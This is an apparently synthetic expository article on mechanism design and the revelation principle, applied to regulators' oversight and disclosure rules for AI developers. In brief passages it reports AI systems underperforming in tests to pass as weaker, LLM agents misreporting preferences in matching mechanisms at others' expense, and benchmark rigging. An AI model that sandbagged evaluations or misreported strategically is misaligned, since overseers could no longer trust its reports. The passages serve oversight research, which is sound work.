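# Black-box search over indirect mechanisms for designing AI oversight and disclosure rules

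## Mechanisms, private information and the revelation principle

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with writing rules for participants who know things the rule-writer does not. Economists developed it for auctions, voting and contracts, and researchers now also apply it to AI oversight, where regulators depend on what developers know about their own systems. The standard method is to consider only rules under which all participants report everything they know and have no reason to lie. This method rests on the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, and the case for departing from it starts from the theorem's assumptions. Black-box search over indirect mechanisms is an alternative when full reports would be too burdensome. The designer chooses a simpler form of rule with a few adjustable numbers and has a computer try out values for them.

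Suppose a developer has tested a new model for serious flaws, and the regulator cannot see the results. Before release, the regulator asks the developer whether it found a serious flaw. If the developer says yes, it must repair the flaw first, which delays the release. If it says no, it can release the model immediately, but the regulator audits one in five such releases and fines the developer $60 million for a concealed flaw. Concealing a flaw therefore costs $12 million on average. A developer with a flaw does better to disclose it if delay would cost $10 million, but to conceal it if delay would cost $15 million.

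This rule is a *mechanism*, meaning that it fixes what participants may do or say and what outcome follows. A participant's *type* is everything it privately knows that bears on its choices, in this case whether there is a flaw and what a delay would cost. A *strategy* gives an action for every type the participant might have, such as "answer yes if there is a flaw and delay costs less than $12 million, otherwise answer no". Most of the literature limits types to a participant's own preferences, but a flaw matters to other people too. *Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's (2006) thesis *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, mentions and sets aside a case that is similar in this respect, in which a bidder alone knows that the painting on sale is a forgery.

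A single developer can find its best strategy by arithmetic. When there are several developers, one's best answer may depend on what the others answer. For example, if the regulator has only one audit team, each developer's chance of being audited falls as more of the others answer no. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the others do. When there is none, theorists usually predict behaviour with a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody expects to gain by deviating, given their beliefs about the others' types. Those beliefs normally come from a probability distribution over types, the *prior*, which theorists assume everyone knows.

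A *direct mechanism* asks each participant to report its whole type in one step. Every other mechanism is *indirect*. The regulator's yes-or-no question is indirect because it leaves out the cost of delay. An auction in which the price rises step by step and bidders say at each step whether they are still interested is also indirect. A direct mechanism is *truthful*, or incentive-compatible, if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, either always (the dominant-strategy version) or when the others are honest too (the Bayes-Nash version). Designers usually add a *participation constraint*, which requires that joining leave no participant worse off than staying out. Sandholm points out in *Automated Mechanism Design* that without this constraint, a designer could make participants pay an infinite amount. For the developer, staying out might mean not releasing the model in that country.

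### The revelation principle

The revelation principle guarantees that, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a truthful direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes. If the original equilibrium was in dominant strategies, honesty is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism. If it was a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, honesty is best when the others are honest.

The proof builds a new mechanism from the old one. In the old mechanism, the rule g turns actions into an outcome, and participant i takes the action sᵢ(tᵢ) when its type is tᵢ, where sᵢ is its equilibrium strategy. The new mechanism asks participants for their types, works out the action that each old strategy prescribes for the reported type, and applies g to those actions. In the words of Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), "the mechanism lies for them". Honest reports lead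 to g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)), the same outcome as before. If participant i reports some other type tᵢ′ while the others are honest, it gets what it would have got in the old mechanism by playing sᵢ(tᵢ′) instead of sᵢ(tᵢ). That deviation would not have made it better off in the old mechanism, so lying does not make it better off in the new one.

Applied to the flaw rule, the construction has the regulator ask about both the flaw and the cost of delay. A developer with a flaw and a $15 million cost of delay reports both honestly, and the regulator treats it as if it had answered no, so the model is released with a one-in-five chance of audit and a $60 million fine. The reports are now honest, but the same flawed models reach the public. The theorem is useful because it narrows the search. A designer who has found the best truthful direct mechanism knows that no other mechanism, however elaborate,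 has a better equilibrium, and if no truthful direct mechanism reaches some goal, no other mechanism does. The Nobel Prize (2007) committee's explanation for the public says that direct mechanisms don't describe real institutions, and that researchers solve for the best one because the mathematics is manageable, then "translate back" to something more realistic. It credits the first version of the theorem to Gibbard in 1973 and extensions in 1979 to several researchers, including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and Myerson.

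A first-price auction gives a numerical example of the construction. Two bidders want one item. Each knows its own value for the item and believes the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing even if it wins, so bidders bid less. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for each bidder to bid half its value. Suppose bidder 2 bids half its value v₂, and bidder 1, with value v₁, bids b. Bidder 1 wins when v₂ is below 2b, which has probability 2b, and then gains v₁ − b. Its expected gain is 2b(v₁ − b), which is largest at b = v₁/2.

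In *CSC304 Lecture 11*, Shah asks students for the truthful equivalent of a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1]. The truthful version bids half of each bidder's reported value, so the bidder who reports the higher value wins and pays half of that report. Against an honest rival, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and has an expected payoff of r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. For a value of 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.32 from reporting truthfully and 0.30 from reporting either 0.6 or 1. The seller's expected revenue is one third in both auctions.

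Honesty is best here only on average over the rival's possible values. A bidder who learned that the rival would report 0.2 would do better to report just above 0.2. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, honesty is a dominant strategy and such knowledge would be useless. (The Brown notes count the first-price auction as direct, because bids and values are numbers in the same range. On the definition above it is indirect, since the auctioneer asks for a bid and not for the value.)

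### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that participants find their best strategies. Conitzer states the principle for agents who are "perfectly strategic", with unlimited powers of reasoning. If real bidders or developers would not have found the equilibrium of the old mechanism, the new one plays a strategy for them that they would not have chosen, so the two outcomes may differ.

The proof also ignores the time and money needed to make a report, however long it is. The flaw rule needed only one bit from each developer, but a full type could include test logs, details of the training data and the cost of every possible repair. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the principle does not guarantee that a truthful direct mechanism will be simple, fast or computable.

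In the truthful version of a mechanism, the designer has to compute the strategies that participants would have used in the original. An auctioneer can run a first-price auction without knowing anything about the bidders. The rules of the truthful version halve each reported value to get the bid, which is correct only for two bidders with uniform values. With n such bidders the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value, and other priors give other formulas, so the designer needs to know the prior. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that when at least two participants have at least two possible types each, the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer knows the participants' common prior.

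The revelation principle also assumes that the designer can use any rule, including one that picks outcomes at random. A statute that permits only a fixed audit rate and a fixed fine may rule out the truthful equivalent of a rule it permits. The designer must also be able to commit to the rule. In the truthful version of the flaw rule, the regulator must still allow the model's release after the developer confesses to the flaw. Few regulators could credibly promise this, and a developer that doubts the promise will not confess.

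### Good and bad equilibria

The principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, but it does not exclude others. Conitzer gives the example of a first-price auction in which two bidders, each with a value of 2 or 2.5, may bid only 1 or 2, with ties broken at random. In one equilibrium both bid 1, and in another both bid 2, so the seller's revenue can double without any change in the rules. The usual proof lets the designer pick the equilibrium it likes best. One defence of this is that honesty stands out as the natural way to play a direct mechanism. Hammond, one of the principle's discoverers, is less sure. He writes in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (1989) that honest reporting is often only one of several equilibria, and not always the most plausible.

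Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The proof uses an example with two agents, who each have a private type of 0 or 1 and report 0 or 1. Neither loses anything if both are honest or if both lie, but each loses 1 if only one of them lies. Joint honesty and joint lying are therefore both equilibria, and joint lying is worse for the designer. The designer can fix this by adding a third message, C, with payoffs that make C always better for an agent than lying, and honesty better than C once nobody lies. The only equilibrium left is the honest one. A direct mechanism has only as many messages as types, so it cannot include C. A designer who worries about bad equilibria therefore does strictly better with the indirect mechanism.

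Whitmeyer shows that payments can solve this problem if the designer can set them without limit and they simply add to or subtract from everyone's utility. Some direct mechanism then has honesty as its only equilibrium and comes as close as desired to the original result. Regulators can rarely set unlimited payments, because the law caps fines and a firm can pay no more than it has.

### Participants in AI oversight

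Developers are the obvious participants. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sorts what they could disclose about models used internally into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks. The gap can be wider for internal systems. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently establish which systems exist, and they are often allowed to demand the facts that would bring a developer under a law only from developers the law already covers. The standard theory starts from a known list of participants, which a regulator in that position does not have.

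Outside evaluators also have private information about how hard they looked, what they found, and how much they would lose if the developer stopped hiring them. Participants can also include AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) defines an agent's type as its preferences, the actions it can take, and the information it has or can get. "Preferences" may be only shorthand for consistent behaviour. Because these agents act as well as report, the designer must also deter an agent from misreporting its type and then disobeying the instruction that follows. A capable system can pass for a weaker one by underperforming in tests, but a weak system cannot pass for a stronger one. The paper proves a revelation principle for this setting too.

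An auction designer often wants revenue, while a regulator is more likely to want few dangerous flaws in released models without delaying safe ones too much. The proof of the revelation principle doesn't depend on the objective, so the principle applies to safety as it does to revenue. Participation requirements may differ, however, because a regulator may want some participants to stay away. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) treats the regulator as designer and the model provider as participant. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which caps the price it may charge according to how its system does in tests. The regulator wants a set of licences that lets every compliant provider expect a profit and no non-compliant provider expect to recover the fee. The paper proves that such a set exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant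 systems also counts as non-compliant (and the non-compliant set is closed, a technical condition). Without the mixture condition, a provider could alternate between two non-compliant models and pass.

### Computing a mechanism

Researchers long derived mechanisms by hand, each for a broad class of problems. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed *automated mechanism design*, in which an algorithm finds a mechanism for one specific problem. The input is a finite list of outcomes, a finite list of types for each participant with their probabilities, everyone's utilities and the designer's objective. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome after each combination of reports. For every true type and every possible lie, the condition that the participant gains nothing by lying is a linear inequality in those unknowns. The expected value of the objective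 is also linear, so a standard linear program finds the best truthful mechanism. If the mechanism may not randomise, each unknown must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes an integer program, which is much harder to solve in general. Sandholm gives the example of a divorcing couple who own a painting that each may care about a little or a lot. When honesty must be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the program produces a mechanism in which the couple keep the painting jointly if both say they care a little, the keener spouse gets it if only one claims to care a lot, and the arbitrator burns it if both claim to care a lot. The threat of burning keeps a spouse who cares little from exaggerating. Conitzer and Sandholm searched only among truthful mechanisms, citing the revelation principle. Four years later Conitzer argued that designers also need to consider non-truthful mechanisms when participants have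 limited computing power.

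## When direct truthful reports cost too much to compute or communicate

In *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) make two separate objections. The first is to asking participants for their whole type in one step, which can take far more communication and computation than a series of questions. The second is to considering only truthful mechanisms, because a mechanism that gives some participants a reason to lie can be easier to run and can produce better outcomes. A designer can replace one-step reports with a series of questions and still keep honesty, since participants can still do best by answering honestly.

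### Asking for everything at once

Segal, in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, gives three reasons why full reports are often impractical. They may be too long, participants may have to spend effort to learn their own preferences, and revealing more information gives participants or the designer more ways to exploit it. Length is the easiest to quantify. In a combinatorial auction, where bidders can bid on any bundle of items, a full report gives a value for every bundle, and 30 items make more than a billion bundles. A regulator that wanted a developer's cost for every combination of 20 possible safeguards would need about a million figures, few of which would affect its decision.

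Segal's simplest example has one object and two agents, who each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The object should go to the agent who values it more. If both report their values, they send four bits in total. Two bits are enough if they take turns. Agent 1 says only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and agent 2 then decides who gets the object. After "low", agent 2 takes it unless its own value is 0, and after "high", only if its own value is 3. Segal assumes that the agents follow instructions, so these bit counts leave out incentives.

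The advantage of asking in several steps can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose a regulator asks a developer and an outside evaluator a total of 20 yes-or-no questions, taking turns between them, and each answer determines the next question. They give 20 answers between them. Reporting everything in one step could require as many as 1,048,575 answers, one for every question that might have come up. Each further question adds one answer to the interview and roughly doubles the maximum length of the full report. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that using several steps can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear.

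Sometimes a full report cannot be an equilibrium at all. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give an example with two players who each hold a long string of n bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, and the players want to know which. A mediator who hears the first k + 1 bits from each can tell them, because two different strings cannot match in all of those places. Each player gets a payoff of 1 for the right answer, but only if it has sent fewer than k + 2 bits. With k = 10 and strings a million bits long, 11 honest bits earn the payoff and a full report always forfeits it. The revelation principle therefore fails here. (Kephart and Conitzer (2021) characterise when it survives costly reporting.)

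The designer also has to compute an outcome from the reports. The best-known truthful mechanism, called VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. In a combinatorial auction, finding that outcome is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. If the auctioneer uses an approximate answer instead, the auction may no longer be truthful. According to *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, every fast and truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction will sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP).

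The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced this problem when it bought back broadcasting spectrum from television stations in 2016–17. Ideally, it would have found the most valuable set of stations that could stay on air in the remaining channels. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) reports that nobody knew an effective method for this, so the FCC had to use an approximate design.

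### How much communication honesty requires

Asking participants for information in steps can weaken their incentive to be honest, because they can react to what others have said. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, give the example of a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 10, and the others have decided to bid 9 if the first bid is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. An honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 9, while a bid of 11 wins at a price of 0. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, although the others' plan makes no sense for bidders who want to profit. If the others bid their values, the first bidder can do no better than to bid 10. A mechanism is *ex-post truthful* if honesty is best whatever the others' types are, as long as the others are honest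 too. This is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness, but stronger than Bayes-Nash truthfulness because it does not depend on beliefs about the others' types.

A designer can compare how much communication a given goal requires when participants simply follow instructions, when the mechanism is ex-post truthful, and when it is a dominant-strategy mechanism. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021) proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that moving from each case to the next can require exponentially more communication, even with two participants.

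In the example for the step from obedience to ex-post truthfulness, Bob holds a string of n bits, and Alice's type points to one position i in the string. The outcome must be either i or i + 1, depending on Alice's type and Bob's bit at that position. If both follow instructions, Alice sends her type, which takes about log n bits, and Bob names the outcome. To keep Alice honest, the mechanism must also pay her. The payment for outcome i must exceed the payment for outcome i + 1 by almost exactly 2ⁱ if Bob's bit is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. Adding up these differences along the string gives a number whose binary digits reveal Bob's whole string. The payments are therefore as complicated as Bob's type, and the number of bits communicated grows with n instead of log n.

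A different example shows an equally large gap between ex-post and dominant-strategy truthfulness. The full version of the paper, *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020), adds that in this case no dominant-strategy mechanism needs much less communication than asking Bob for his entire type. Neither gap can be more than exponential, because any series of questions can be turned into a one-step mechanism with at most an exponential increase in length. In a one-step mechanism nobody can react to anybody else, so ex-post and dominant-strategy truthfulness are the same.

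These examples are artificial, but Dobzinski and colleagues found the same gap in standard auctions. When a seller has m identical items and each further item is worth less to a bidder than the last, an ex-post truthful mechanism can find the best allocation with communication that grows only as a power of log m. A dominant-strategy mechanism needs at least on the order of m log m bits. If the seller accepts an allocation slightly below the best, a dominant-strategy mechanism can also work with little communication. But when the items differ and bidders' values are unrestricted, every deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with practical communication can fall very far short of the best allocation.

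They also note that one-step reports work well when each participant's private information is short, such as a single number. A regulator that needs only a developer's cost of delay can ask for it directly. When it needs to know much more, it can ask in steps and accept the weaker guarantee of ex-post truthfulness.

### A rule that gains when nobody finds the lie

The objection to truthfulness itself rests on a theorem about a designer who faces an NP-hard problem. Othman and Sandholm's *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* retells it as a staffing decision, and the story also fits the full version in Conitzer's thesis. A company must pick a team of k employees. The manager gets 3 if the company picks the team the manager wants, plus 1 if no two members of the chosen team are friends. One type of manager wants no particular team and cares only about avoiding friends. All types are equally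 likely. The HR director, whose preferences everyone knows, gets 2 if any two members of the team are friends. The company wants to maximize the sum of the manager's and the HR director's payoffs. It cannot use payments or pick at random, and only the manager makes a report.

Suppose there are four employees, A, B, C and D, where A is friends with B, B with C, and C with D, and k is 2. Of the six possible teams, AB, BC and CD contain friends, and AC, AD and BD do not. The manager can be one of seven types, one for each team and one with no preference.

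The best truthful rule gives managers the team they ask for, and gives a manager with no preference a team without friends. The company would rather give that manager a team with friends, which would raise the total from 1 to 2. But then the manager would pretend to want AC and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The company could prevent this only by refusing AC, AD and BD to managers who really want them, so it would lose at least 2 in each of those cases to gain 1 in another.

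The untruthful rule differs only in giving the manager with no preference a team with friends anyway. The company gains unless that manager finds the lie and claims to want AC, in which case the outcome is the same as under the best truthful rule. The table gives the total for each type and adds a truthful rule that is easy to run because it never picks a team without friends.

| Manager's type | Best truthful rule | Untruthful rule, lie not found | Easy truthful rule |
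|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AB, BC or CD (each) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants AC, AD or BD (each) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| No preference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected total | 28/7 | 29/7 | 23/7 |

With four employees, it is easy to find a team in which no two members are friends. In a large company, this is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check). The best truthful rule requires the company to solve it. The untruthful rule is easy for the company to run because it leaves the problem to the manager, who must find a solution in order to lie. The company does at least as well as under the best truthful rule, whether or not the manager finds one.

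The theorem does not cover mechanisms with payments or randomisation, and Conitzer leaves open whether a similar result holds for them. The exclusion of payments matters because a fee would remove the advantage in this example. If the company charged the manager 1 for any team without friends, a manager with no preference would gain nothing by lying. Honesty would then be a best choice for every type, and the company would get 29/7 without solving a hard problem. Regulators can usually charge fees, within limits.

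The gain is also tiny when the problem is large enough to be hard. It arises only when the manager has no preference, and there are as many types of manager as there are possible teams. With 100 employees and teams of 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ teams, so the expected gain over the best truthful rule is about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. The company's real gain is an easier computation. The theorem shows that a designer can lose something by insisting on truthfulness, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in realistic cases.

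### Participants who do not know their own type

So far every participant has known its type, and the only difficulty has been in reporting it or lying about it. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm study participants who must first work out their types, which they call *deliberation*. For example, a delivery company bidding for an extra job has to plan its routes with and without the job to know what it would cost, and both planning problems are NP-complete. More computing gives a better answer but takes time or money.

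They distinguish between improving a value and refining an estimate of it. The delivery company improves its value, because a better route plan makes the job cheaper. Someone who investigates whether a painting is a forgery only refines an estimate, since the research does not change the painting. An AI developer does both. It refines an estimate when it tests whether its model can already help with cyberattacks, and it improves its value when it looks for a cheaper way to repair a flaw.

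The revelation principle still holds for such participants if a type includes everything they deliberate with, such as their algorithms, their costs and the problem itself. Participants hand this over and the mechanism deliberates for them. For a developer, this would mean giving the regulator the model, the test suites and the cost data, and letting the regulator run the tests. Larson and Sandholm consider this impractical in many settings. They instead want a mechanism that leaves deliberation to the participants, gives them no reason to mislead or to investigate each other's values, and lets their reports affect the outcome. They prove that no mechanism that asks only about values can meet all of these requirements in every case. The result also covers mechanisms that ask in steps, such as ascending auctions and posted prices.

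Part of the difficulty is that a participant can save work by learning about a rival. In a second-price auction, a bidder who can easily learn that a rival has a very high value doesn't need to work out its own. Similarly, a developer might wait for a competitor's test results on a similar model. The paper suggests relaxing a requirement, for example by paying participants who can deliberate easily to do it for everyone.

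A disclosure rule therefore also affects whether developers look for flaws. Suppose the flaw rule from the previous section, with its one-in-five audits and $60 million fine, applies the fine to any flaw that an audit finds. A developer that would lose $10 million from a delay believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious flaw. If it releases the model untested, it expects to pay $1.2 million in fines. If it tests and discloses any flaw it finds, it expects to lose $1 million through delay, plus the cost of the tests, so it will test only if the tests cost less than $200,000. If the fine applies only to flaws the developer knew about, the rule gives it no reason to test, and the regulator would learn nothing from its honest answer that it found no flaw.

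### How hard it is to find a good lie

As Conitzer notes, the revelation principle still holds, and only its assumption that participants are perfectly strategic fails. A designer who relies on that failure needs beneficial lies to be hard to find in practice. NP-hardness does not guarantee this, because it means only that some cases are hard, and participants may rarely encounter them.

Researchers have studied the question most closely for voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule under which three or more candidates can win will sometimes reward a false ballot, unless one voter decides every outcome. Since no acceptable rule always rewards truthful voting, making manipulation computationally hard looked like the next best protection. Conitzer showed that organisers can do this by adding a preliminary round to an existing rule, in which candidates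 are paired and the loser of each pair drops out. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, a manipulator who wants a particular candidate to win can just vote for that candidate. Adding a preliminary round with public pairings makes finding the right ballot NP-hard. It can be even harder if the organisers draw the pairings at random after the votes are in.

The same thesis argues that voting rules which are *usually* hard to manipulate are unlikely to exist. It gives a simple method for a group of manipulators, who need to be able to compute the rule's result but don't need to understand the rule. They try any set of ballots and note who would win. Then, for each other candidate, they rank that candidate first and the original winner last, and check whether the winner changes. The method works whenever the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates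 win and the election is weakly monotone, which roughly means that supporting a candidate doesn't hurt that candidate.

Conitzer tested how common such elections are by generating manipulable elections in batches of 1,000. With three candidates, one manipulator and moderately noisy votes, the share of such elections approached 100% under every common rule tested as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, it still exceeded 70%. With more candidates, only the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate each round, had a clearly lower share, and Conitzer attributes this at least partly to a weak estimate. A designer could make manipulation hard artificially, for instance by counting only ballots that contain the solution to a factoring problem, but this would be an undesirable voting rule.

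The spectrum auction shows that hard problems can be manageable for designers too. Each time the FCC quoted a station a price, it had to check whether the stations staying on air would still fit into the remaining channels without interference. This problem is NP-complete and came up thousands of times in every round. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that the team responsible solved more than 99% of the relevant cases in under a minute. In simulations in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, 2017), the solver handled more than 95% within the short time allowed. But no known method could find the most valuable set of stations, which is also an NP-hard problem. A designer has to try solving the actual problem to find out whether it is manageable.

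Othman and Sandholm asked how often a designer can expect the kind of gain in the staffing example. They call a mechanism *manipulation-optimal* if it matches the best truthful mechanism when everyone plays optimally, and does strictly better whenever someone fails to find their best lie. Their definition allows for the possibility that a participant who fails might send a wrong guess instead of the truth. They proved that such a mechanism can exist only if each participant has at most one type that benefits from lying (types whose best lies lead to the same outcome count as one).

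Suppose a developer has two types, a and b, whose best lies lead to different outcomes. If type b tells type a's lie by mistake, the developer cannot gain, so the designer's total can rise only if type a's lie is better than type b's for everyone else and for the designer's own aims. If type a instead tells type b's lie by mistake, the total can rise only if the reverse is true, so at most one of these mistakes can raise it. A developer that would sometimes understate its model's capabilities and at other times exaggerate the cost of a repair could easily have two such types.

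Othman and Sandholm call this result "inauspicious" for using computational hardness to get around the revelation principle. It is less discouraging for voting, where no good truthful rule exists to compare with. The result also concerns a very strong guarantee, that every possible mistake helps the designer. A designer might accept some harmful mistakes if the mechanism does better on average. They suggest searching for such mechanisms by computer, using probabilities for participants' types and perhaps for their behaviour. The designer would then need a good prediction of how participants behave.

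### Participants with strong AI

Even a problem that is usually hard protects a mechanism only from participants who cannot solve it. A manager with a good enough AI system would find the team without friends, and the company would be back at 28/7. The theorem ensures that the company would still do no worse than with the best truthful rule. An untruthful rule without that guarantee could do much worse once participants get better at lying. Participants may also improve at different rates, and then those with the most computing power would gain at the expense of the rest.

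When a problem is small, computational difficulty does not protect against false reports. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models can find profitable false ballots. A program finds the right answers by trying every ballot the model could cast. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so an AI agent that can write and run code could do the same. The paper describes the test and some baselines but reports no scores for any model. In the test, the model sees all the other ballots, which real voters do not.

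Limited information makes lying harder. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) trained neural networks to cast profitable false ballots with only partial information about the other votes. According to a summary by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, the study used more than 100,000 networks and elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, more easily than instant-runoff voting, which eliminates candidates one by one. A designer may therefore get more protection from what participants don't know about each other than from the NP-hardness of finding a profitable lie.

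Language-model agents have already found profitable lies under simple rules. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted rankings to mechanisms that match participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, a simple rule that gives priority to first choices, agents who misreported got better partners at the expense of others. Under a more complex rule called EADA, agents also misreported but often ended up worse off, even where a profitable lie should have been possible. It is unclear whether they misunderstood the rule or overthought it. Either way, failing to find a profitable lie did not lead these agents to report truthfully, as a designer might have hoped it would. More capable agents, or agents that can simulate the rule before they report, may avoid these mistakes.

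*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how hard it is to find a way to manipulate an AI leaderboard from how hard it is to carry out. It considers a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's test data to come first, and treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats on each dataset. Under that rule, finding the datasets that would take the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard in general. Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless calculated how many datasets each of 4,507 models on a real leaderboard would have to cheat on to come first. The median was 22 of the 24 datasets under mean win rate, compared with 13 if the leaderboard averaged the scores.

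Training on more of the datasets costs more and is easier to detect, and a better search method would not reduce the number needed. The flaw rule works similarly, in that any developer can think of answering no, but the expected fine of $12 million deters it from doing so.

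## Black-box search over a parametric family of rules

Many regulators can only set a few numbers, such as an audit rate and a fine, in a rule whose form is fixed by law. The rules that differ only in those numbers are a *parametric family*. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2007) describes a general way to choose the numbers by computer. The method searches both truthful and untruthful rules and lets types and actions take any value in a range, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program finds the best truthful mechanism for a finite list of types and outcomes.

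Vorobeychik and colleagues took this approach because real design problems have unusual aims and restrictions. When the US government sold radio spectrum licences, it wanted buyers to deploy new technology quickly and required some licences to go to companies owned by women and minorities. No textbook auction is designed for these aims. The researchers also point out that policymakers who want a better result from a tax are much more likely to look for a better rate than to replace the tax system.

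### The designer moves first

The method treats design as a game in two stages. The designer first picks θ, a list of numbers, from a set of allowed values. In the flaw rule, θ would be the audit rate and the fine, for example 20% and $60 million. Each participant sees θ and knows its own type, and then they all act at once. This second stage is the *induced game*, and the method predicts that the participants will play one of its Bayes-Nash equilibria, s(t, θ), which gives everyone's actions when their types are t.

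The designer has a score W for whatever happens, such as the revenue from an auction, and wants the highest average score over the possible types:

W(s(θ), θ) = E_t[W(s(t, θ), t, θ)]

Here E_t is the average over the prior. The parameters θ affect the score in two ways. A higher fine, for example, changes both what a developer pays for a given answer and which answer the developer gives.

If the designer had a formula for the equilibrium under every θ, this would be an ordinary optimisation problem. Usually nobody has such a formula, and solving the induced game for every possible θ would take too long. The designer can instead use *black-box search*, which only requires solving the game for one candidate θ at a time and observing its score.

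Suppose two roommates must decide who gets the larger bedroom, and each knows only their own value for the room. Both submit bids, and the higher bidder gets the room and compensates the other. Reeves and Wellman (2004), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, proposed a version in which the winner pays half their own bid. The 2007 paper generalized this to a family called SGA(h, k), for "shared-good auction", in which the winner pays the loser h times the winner's bid plus k times the loser's bid. The designer's θ is the pair (h, k), with both numbers between 0 and 1. Under SGA(1/2, 0) the winner pays half their own bid, and under SGA(0, 1) they pay the loser's bid. All the money stays between the roommates, and the room goes to whoever values it more, provided that people with higher values bid more.

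### One round of the search

The computer begins each round by creating a candidate. It adds a small random change, drawn from a normal distribution, to each of the current values of h and k, keeping both within their limits.

It then solves the induced game by *iterated best response*. It starts from a simple strategy, usually bidding one's true value, and finds the best strategy against a rival who plays it, then the best strategy against that one, and so on until the strategy stops changing. The final strategy is a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium. In the two-bidder first-price auction, the best response to a rival who bids its true value is to bid half one's own, which is already the equilibrium strategy. SGA(1/2, 0) also reaches equilibrium in one step, because the best response to truthful bidding is to bid two thirds of one's value, and this is a best response to itself.

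Reeves and Wellman wrote the program that does this. It relies on a theorem that in two-player games with piecewise linear payoffs (made up of straight-line segments) and piecewise uniform type distributions, the best response to a piecewise linear strategy is also piecewise linear. The program can therefore compute the best response exactly. An alternative is to restrict values and bids to a grid and use a solver for finite games. When Reeves and Wellman tried this on the first-price auction, the solver took 90 minutes with nine values and nine bids, and 23 hours with eleven of each, on the computers of the time. Grids can also create false equilibria. If bidders must bid a fixed fraction of their value, in multiples of 0.05, bidding 0.45 of one's value becomes an equilibrium alongside the true one of 0.5.

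After finding the equilibrium, the computer draws random types from the prior, calculates each participant's bid and the resulting outcome, and averages the designer's score over the draws. The average is slightly noisy because the sample is finite.

Finally, the computer decides whether to move to the candidate or stay where it was. It uses *simulated annealing*, which always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, give the usual rule, under which the computer accepts a candidate that is worse by d with probability e^(−d/T). The temperature T falls as the search goes on. When T is 0.01, the computer accepts a loss of 0.01 about 37% of the time. When T is 0.002, it accepts the same loss less than 1% of the time. Accepting some losses early lets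 the search leave a local peak and find a higher one elsewhere.

Suppose the designer of the roommates' auction wants the winner and the loser to do about equally well on average. The search starts at (0.5, 0), where the gap between their average payoffs is 2/9, or 0.222. If the next candidate is (0.4, 0.2), the solver finds that a roommate with value t bids about 0.56t + 0.09, and the gap falls to 0.185. Unless noise in the sample hides the improvement, the search moves to this candidate and makes its next random change from there.

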